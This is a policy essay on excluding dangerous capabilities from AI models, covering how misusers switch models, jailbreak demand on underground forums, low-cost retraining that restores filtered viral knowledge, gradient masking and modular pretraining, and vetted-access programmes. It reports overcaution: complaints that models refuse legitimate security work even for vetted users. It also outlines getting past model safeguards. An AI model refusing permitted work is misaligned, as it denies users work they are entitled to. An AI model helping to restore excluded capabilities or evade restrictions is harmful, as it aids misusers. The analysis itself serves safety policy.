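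The logs came from applications that connect to hosted models, so they would miss criminals who had already moved entirely to models on their own computers. Forum posts cover these criminals as well as those who use hosted models. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) examined over 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and found that more than 77% concerned getting round the restrictions of public models. The share of posts may differ from the share of criminals, since one person can post many times and someone who has found an uncensored model has less to ask about. Still, the figure suggests that many criminals would rather get round a good model's restrictions than settle for a worse model.

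ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a shift among some criminals towards uncensored open-weight models, accepting lower quality in exchange for privacy and predictable answers. Others try to buy accounts in the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for vetted defenders. One seller raised the price from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand, though ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also reports brokers selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and buyers asking one another for help with basic setup. ReliaQuest and Sophos sell protection against hackers and benefit when the threat looks serious, but ReliaQuest still concludes that imperfect guardrails are worthwhile if they push criminals onto weaker models.

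Neither persuasion nor a vetted account would get these people an excluded skill, so more of them would switch to another model, and more would give up, than if the model only refused. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a model that refuses them. Sixty persuade it to help, 15 switch to another model and 25 give up, so 75 get the capability. If the capability is excluded, persuasion no longer works for the 60. If half of them switch and half give up, the displacement rate triples from 15% to 45%, but the number of people who get the capability falls from 75 to 45. Displacement and safety can increase together, so a report that criminals are leaving a model doesn't show that the exclusion failed.

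### Capable criminals and state-backed groups

Skilled attackers can run open-weight models well and have been interested in them for some time. In February 2025, a Check Point researcher said that cybercriminals were "rushing" to test the newest Chinese models (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*, 2025). By July 2026, researchers were telling reporters that restricted access and high costs were becoming less of an obstacle, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists better open-weight models among the reasons. Biasini found that what AI adds depends largely on the attacker's own skill, with novices producing working but limited tools and experts building sophisticated ones. The attackers most able to switch to open-weight models are therefore also the ones who can do the most harm with them.

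Even so, many skilled attackers keep using closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used Claude models. One group resembled Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the group used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian targets, including in a system that rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it. A Russian intelligence service could surely run an open-weight model. Perhaps Claude was better or more convenient, or the group used both.

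Criminal products also depend on mainstream models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google found sellers passing off jailbroken public models as purpose-built hacking tools. If the underlying model lost its hacking skill, the product would too, until its seller found another model.

Anthropic's report is limited because the company can't see attackers who never use its products or have stopped using them. The report also found no misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos models except in one case of copying. The models' safeguards may have worked, or attackers may not have had time to misuse them, since Fable 5 launched only in June and was offline for part of that month.

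A ban doesn't always drive attackers to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably based in Russia, that returned to ChatGPT after a ban and used it to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine a phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same attacker. Axios interprets this as someone using both services, though the attacker could have moved after OpenAI acted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found attackers using different models at different points in an operation. For such attackers, an exclusion would change which model they use for one step and might delay them by a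 few hours.

Commey argues that withholding a model from a state that already has an adequate substitute leaves the state's capability unchanged and only deprives defenders. Withholding it therefore makes sense only if the misuse it prevents among everyone else outweighs that loss. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking has little reason to exclude hacking skills from a model, but one who is worried about thousands of amateurs may have a good reason.

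Skilled misusers who leave a closed model also become harder to detect. Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026). CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. A developer that excludes a capability may still detect misusers at first, since people may keep asking the model about the missing subject. But a scientist who gets poor answers will soon take the questions elsewhere, possibly to a model that nobody monitors.

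### Restoring what a filter removed

A misuser can also train the missing capability back into an open-weight model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) measured how much effort this takes for protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

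They compared unfiltered models with models at four levels of filtering. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%. For the largest model, they tested only the two broadest filters.

Filtering worked better on larger models. The unfiltered models improved at predicting mutations in viral proteins as they grew. Models trained without any viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement, but they made 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. A broader filter made the viral predictions even worse and barely affected the others. Filtering separated viral proteins from other proteins more cleanly than it separated medicine from biology in the medical experiments, perhaps because a database already labels which proteins are viral.

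The exclusion was cheap to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models further on the omitted sequences until they matched the unfiltered models. Even for the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), or about 20 hours on one H100 chip, at an estimated cost of under $80. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, the original training needed roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, so recovery took about 0.4% as much computing.

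The compute needed to restore the capability rose with model size, from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest models to between 4.1 and 4.6 for the one with 650 million parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the capability in a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models. That price would be trivial for a government but would deter most casual misusers, who would also need far more hardware.

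Money is rarely the main obstacle. The same study estimates that one retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, although the filtered models still fell well short of the unfiltered one after that run. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that good documents would be harder to obtain than computing power. The protein study's estimate excludes the cost of collecting protein sequences because they are mostly public and well organised.

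However, only one person has to restore a capability and publish the result for everyone else to be able to download it. Copies can spread quickly, as they have with uncensored models. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the repackaged versions, mostly from other people's models, and that deleting the original leaves those copies in place. A restored pathogen model would probably attract fewer volunteers than an uncensored chatbot, and a hosting site would have a stronger reason to remove it. But an open-weight developer can't assume that every misuser will have to restore the capability themselves.

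Evo 2, the DNA model trained without certain viral genomes, has the same weakness, since other researchers have improved some of the affected abilities by training it further. The protein study recommends controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data as well. Its results somewhat support controlling data, because the models didn't become good at an excluded family of viruses just by learning about others.

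### Rivals that learn from frontier models

Exclusion could also slow rivals that rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), because they can't copy a skill that the stronger model lacks. Anthropic's evidence suggests that distillation is common. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Amodei argues that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.

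Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, so it has a reason to emphasise how much its competitors gain. Even if it is right about the total gain, the benefit of excluding one subject could be small. If a closed model reliably refuses to write exploits, a rival gets none to learn from, so exclusion protects only against whatever gets past the refusals. Copying ordinary customers' conversations would also produce mostly ordinary text and code.

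Much of the danger may come from rivals copying ordinary skills. Opus 5 apparently learned to find software flaws by getting better at programming, so a rival that copied only Claude's programming skill could also gain some ability to find flaws. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to make its model worse at programming.

Exclusion by one company also achieves little if a rival can learn from another company's model. It would be most effective for a skill that few models have, that rivals can't easily learn from public sources and that doesn't follow from general ability. Writing exploits for the hardest targets might be such a skill for a few months. Anthropic found only one case of distillation from its Fable and Mythos models, so what it leaves out of its more widely available models may matter more for slowing rivals than what it leaves out of those two.

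### When the capability adds little

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the excluded capability would help a misuser. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on their own on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, such as growing cells. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came close to measuring what a novice would gain from a model with few safeguards.

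Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

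If AI's help multiplies novices' chance of success by only 1.4, exclusion has a limited benefit, so less is lost when users switch to other models. Assuming harm is proportional to the chance of success, removing AI's help completely would reduce harm by 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4). If half of the novices switched to an equally helpful model, the reduction would be 14%. At the top of the estimate's range, the reductions would be 62% and 31%. Even a small reduction could be worth having, though, if success meant a pandemic.

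The results are very different for computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

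The two studies are compatible if AI mainly supplies knowledge and laboratory work mainly requires practice. Exclusion would then remove the help that novices benefit from most, which refusals evidently did not do. Novices who got that knowledge from another model would still have to make the experiment work, so switching models would restore only part of the danger. Skilled scientists can already do the laboratory work and may lack only the knowledge, but they are also the people best able to find it elsewhere.

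Both studies used models from 2025, and what AI adds can change quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods, not to gain new offensive abilities. Anthropic found that AI had directed or carried out most of the operations in its September 2026 report. That report selects the most notable cases, so it exaggerates the change. Still, a developer who decided in 2025 that a capability added too little to be worth excluding would have to measure it again.

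## Versions for vetted users and rules that cover every developer

Specialists who lose a capability have less reason to switch developers if their current one will restore it after checking who they are. If other developers also exclude the capability, misusers gain less by switching. Either policy would keep the barrier to misuse and drive away fewer honest users.

The simplest way to offer two versions is to train two models, one on all the data and one on filtered data. However, a developer who wanted separate versions for virologists, security firms and the public would have to pay for pretraining three times. Two recent methods are meant to produce several versions from a single training run.

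### Knowledge that a developer can delete

After each batch of text, training works out how changing each parameter would improve the model's predictions, then adjusts them all slightly. What the model learns about one subject therefore ends up in parameters that also do other work. Selective gradient masking controls which parameters change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and handled three kinds of text differently:

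- When a text was labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, training changed only the reserved parameters.
- When a text was labelled as harmless, they switched the reserved parameters off, so the model learned to work without them.
- All other text trained the whole model in the usual way.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero then removes the subject from the model. A developer could release that version to the public and keep the full model for vetted users.

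The method works better than a filter when a classifier misses documents. A model learns from every document that gets past a filter, but with masking, most of what it learns from a missed document also goes into the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as one that had seen about a million tokens of it.

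They then trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The table shows the losses as shares of training compute. A 95% loss in biology means the model predicts biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% loss | 7% loss | 10% gain |
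| Filtering out related subjects too | 96% loss | 67% loss | 15% gain |
| Gradient masking, after deletion | 99% loss | 38% loss | 5% loss |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because more of their training covered those subjects. Masking made the model slightly worse on them, by 5% or 6% depending on which of the paper's figures you use. On a $500 million training run, that would waste $25 million to $30 million, far less than the cost of a second run.

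The version from before the deletion was supposed to have the biology knowledge, but it showed an 85% loss in the subject because only the few reserved parameters could learn from articles labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the reserved part and let biology articles change some shared parameters. This cut the biology loss before deletion to 30% and left other subjects almost unharmed. After deletion, the biology loss was 88%.

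An 88% loss is about an 8-fold slowdown (1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3), while the filter's 95% loss is a 20-fold slowdown. With these settings, vetted biologists would get a model somewhat worse than an ordinary one, and the public version would contain more biology knowledge than a filtered model. A developer has to choose between giving vetted users a better model and removing more biology knowledge from the public version.

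With the original settings, the deletion was as hard to undo as the broader filter. Retraining the model to recover its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text in both cases, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method.

### One module for each subject

Instead of reserving existing parts of the model, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) added gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which are small blocks in each layer, one for every restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module and the main model process it together. Training always updates the module but updates the main model only about half the time, so specialised knowledge tends to collect in the module. For some of the ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is also active, so the main model learns to work with or without it.

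The developer can then switch modules on or off for each customer. A vaccine laboratory could have the virology module, a security firm could have the cybersecurity module, and the public could have neither. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared the modules with several other ways to produce five versions, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each:

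| Method | How it produces the versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Trains five models from scratch | The reference, at five times the training cost |
| Modules | Trains once and switches modules off | Close to filtering |
| Small adapters | Trains one filtered model, then fine-tunes a small add-on for each subject | Close to filtering |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains one filtered model, then fine-tunes a whole copy for each subject | Close to filtering, but with several models to run |
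| Unlearning | Trains on everything, then suppresses subjects | Further training mostly brought the subjects back |

The adapters are the most interesting alternative because they rely on standard techniques. A developer with an accurate filter could train one model without virology, then fine-tune an adapter for approved virologists. But the experiment suited adapters, because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once. Roland and colleagues expect that adapters may do worse with longer fine-tuning.

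Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, whereas combining adapters did. Modules also excluded subjects more effectively than filtering or adapters when only half of the training text had labels. The versions made with modules predicted those subjects only as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing, compared with 85% for filtering and for adapters.

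The 60% figure probably overstates the model's knowledge, because much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. Roland and colleagues suggest this as one reason exclusion appeared to work better in larger models. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with complete labels. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind ordinary models on the excluded subjects but stayed close to them on the rest. Models with modules or adapters followed the same pattern. The trend is less certain for the two largest sizes, because they trained each only once and the 5-billion-parameter model with modules gave an anomalous result on virology.

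The test of how well the exclusion lasts was also mild. Roland and colleagues, who describe their test as modeling a limited adversary, tried to restore each subject with about half a million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million, 600 times as many.

Nobody has shown that either method works at frontier scale. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model with modules and about 11,000 times as many as the Wikipedia model. Both teams measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could help with an experiment or write an exploit. Neither team knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Overlapping skills also remain a problem for both methods, since switching off a cybersecurity module would leave whatever hacking ability comes from ordinary programming skill.

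Keeping a full version for vetted users also lets others get the excluded capabilities by stealing that version or buying an account with access to it, which complete exclusion would prevent. The public version would still be harder to persuade than a model that has the capabilities but refuses to use them, but overall safety would depend on how well the developer guards the full version and chooses its users.

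### Who gets approved

OpenAI and Anthropic already vet users who want to do security work. These programmes restrict access to hacking skills that the public models already have, and the companies relax the safeguards for approved users. They are still the best evidence of what would happen if a developer reserved a full version of a model for specialists.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of access that replaced the single level in the company's scheme in October 2026.

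| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit work, with specialised hacking models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
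| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

The tiers differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue helps people who analyse malware but would make little difference to a penetration tester.

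GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in hacking, so OpenAI does in a sense offer two versions, but they differ mainly in which requests they will carry out. With its outer safeguards removed, the general model did better than the specialised one on OpenAI's standard run of ExploitBench. The public model therefore has most of the skill, and anyone who gets past its safeguards can use it. If the skill had been successfully excluded from the public model, getting past the safeguards would give a user much less hacking ability.

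OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic's Red Team tier is much harder to enter. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work.

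### Complaints about the programmes

Users often complain that blocking is inconsistent. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in some new configuration options and being refused for a supposed policy violation. Vetted users can be refused too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted users, completed just 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers complained about its persistent refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn approved users that safeguards may still block some legitimate work.

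Waiting times vary greatly. In one account (AppSec Santa, 2026), Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Even two days is too slow for a company that discovers an intruder, as Hugging Face did in July. The programmes could keep such a company from switching to a less restricted model only if it had applied before it needed help.

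Small defenders have the strongest complaint. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its GPT-6.2 models for anyone without it. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos, heavily favoured large and well-known companies. Large institutions can lack access too. In June 2026 Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that British banks had no access to Mythos, though he added that it wasn't the only model available (CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*).

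Approval also doesn't help defenders who can't pay. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* estimates that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes it hard to use for the constant scanning that a large network needs. Even an approved defender might reasonably choose a cheap open-weight model.

The companies have responded with subsidies and intermediaries. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, starting in the United States, with priority for organisations such as water utilities and electric grid operators (TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). It also named 16 partners that can use its hacking models on behalf of clients, who receive only the findings (Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, 2026). This suits a small company with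 no security team, but it is less useful to an independent researcher or a company that can't let outsiders see its systems.

Stricter vetting keeps out more misusers but also turns away more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are misusers. A simple identity check rejects 95 of the misusers and 20% of the honest applicants. Requiring professional certificates rejects 99 misusers and 50% of the honest applicants. The stricter rule stops four more misusers and turns away 2,970 more honest people, or about 740 for each additional misuser stopped. That might be justified for a capability that could help someone start a pandemic, but it could easily be a mistake for ordinary hacking skill, especially if many of the security defenders it rejects then move to models without safeguards.

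No one knows how many users the programmes keep from moving to less restricted models. TechRadar reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak by September 2026. That shows considerable demand, but not how many of them would otherwise have used another model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in late July that running open-weight models locally was the only reliable way to do certain authorised attack tests. OpenAI introduced its two tiers eleven days later, so it would be useful to know whether firms that had turned to open-weight models for those tests have since come back.

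### Open-weight models without the capability

Developers can't vet who uses an open-weight model once people have their own copies, but a capability excluded from the model is missing from every copy. If the main open-weight developers excluded a capability, users who left a closed model to look for it would find that the main open-weight alternatives lacked it too.

Modules could make this easier for a company that sells access to one model and gives another away. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous modules before publishing the parameters. The company could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers and let everyone download the version without those modules, which would have the same weaknesses as a filtered model.

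OpenAI filtered weapons material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. The models were popular, but they apparently kept their knowledge of biology, so their popularity doesn't show how users would respond to an open-weight model whose developer had successfully excluded a capability.

It is less clear whether Chinese developers filter out the same subjects. Z.ai plainly hasn't excluded hacking, given how well GLM-5.3 writes exploits. GLM-5.2 readily answers sensitive biology questions, which suggests weak refusal training. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so they don't show whether Z.ai filtered the biology data. A filtered model that rarely refuses could still give long, confident answers that are wrong.

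The displacement objection also applies to open-weight developers. Some security companies chose Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because it would do offensive work. If Z.ai excluded hacking, those customers could download a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek instead. Each developer would have a better reason to exclude the skill if its rivals had to do the same.

### The same test for open and closed models

In July 2026, Anthropic and a coalition of open-weight supporters both opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, after reports that US officials were considering a ban. They disagreed about what to do instead.

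The coalition's letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came first, on 24 July. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that their developers lose control of them after release. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. It adds that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, since those models can also be breached or misused. The letter asks governments to avoid premature restrictions and favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

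According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by early August. Google and OpenAI joined even though they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not join (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

Amodei answered the letter three days later in a post published by Anthropic. He argued that a ban would do little against cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought that whether open models are more dangerous should be determined by testing rather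 than assumed.

The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. The coalition also wants rigorous evaluation, and Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They differ mainly on whether to act before release or wait for demonstrated harm. Waiting is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw or repair, but it is a much weaker policy for open-weight models, because thousands of people may have copies by the time someone demonstrates the harm. However, a test before release can only estimate the harm, and a cautious regulator might block a model that would mostly have helped defenders.

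Both sides also have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that Replit, another signatory, benefits from cheaper models. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and could pay for testing more easily than a small team could. Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers the exemption for less capable models the right answer to that worry, but says AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. The firm also thinks a rule based on capability would be easier to justify legally than one based on whether a model is open.

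Tests would narrow the difference between providers only if bad results had consequences, and Amodei's post doesn't specify any. Suppose the law required effective safeguards on every model with dangerous hacking skill. A closed developer could comply by using classifiers and vetting users. An open-weight developer would have to exclude the skill or keep the model private, since users can remove almost any other safeguard. The same rule would therefore restrict open-weight developers more than closed ones.

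If such a rule covered every developer, users who left one company would find the capability guarded or missing everywhere else. Companies would also have less use for the competitor clauses in their safety policies, because no rival could lawfully release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. But a rule that covered only some developers could increase displacement. A strict American law, for example, would make American models less useful for security work without changing Chinese ones.

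Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's cooperation. He thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons, because it also has an interest in preventing them. An agreement on hacking looks harder, since governments use hacking themselves. Even in the United States, testing was still voluntary under the plans Forlini described in July, when the Trump administration was finishing a process for companies to submit their most advanced models before release.

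Even a global rule could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3, including versions without its safeguards, could keep using it and improve it with better tools and further training. A rule could only keep later models from adding to what those copies can do. How long the copies stay dangerous depends on the capability. Defenders can gradually fix the flaws GLM-5.3 can find, so its hacking ability should become less dangerous to systems that people keep up to date. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer, so a rule on biology would need to take effect before anyone released a model that had it.
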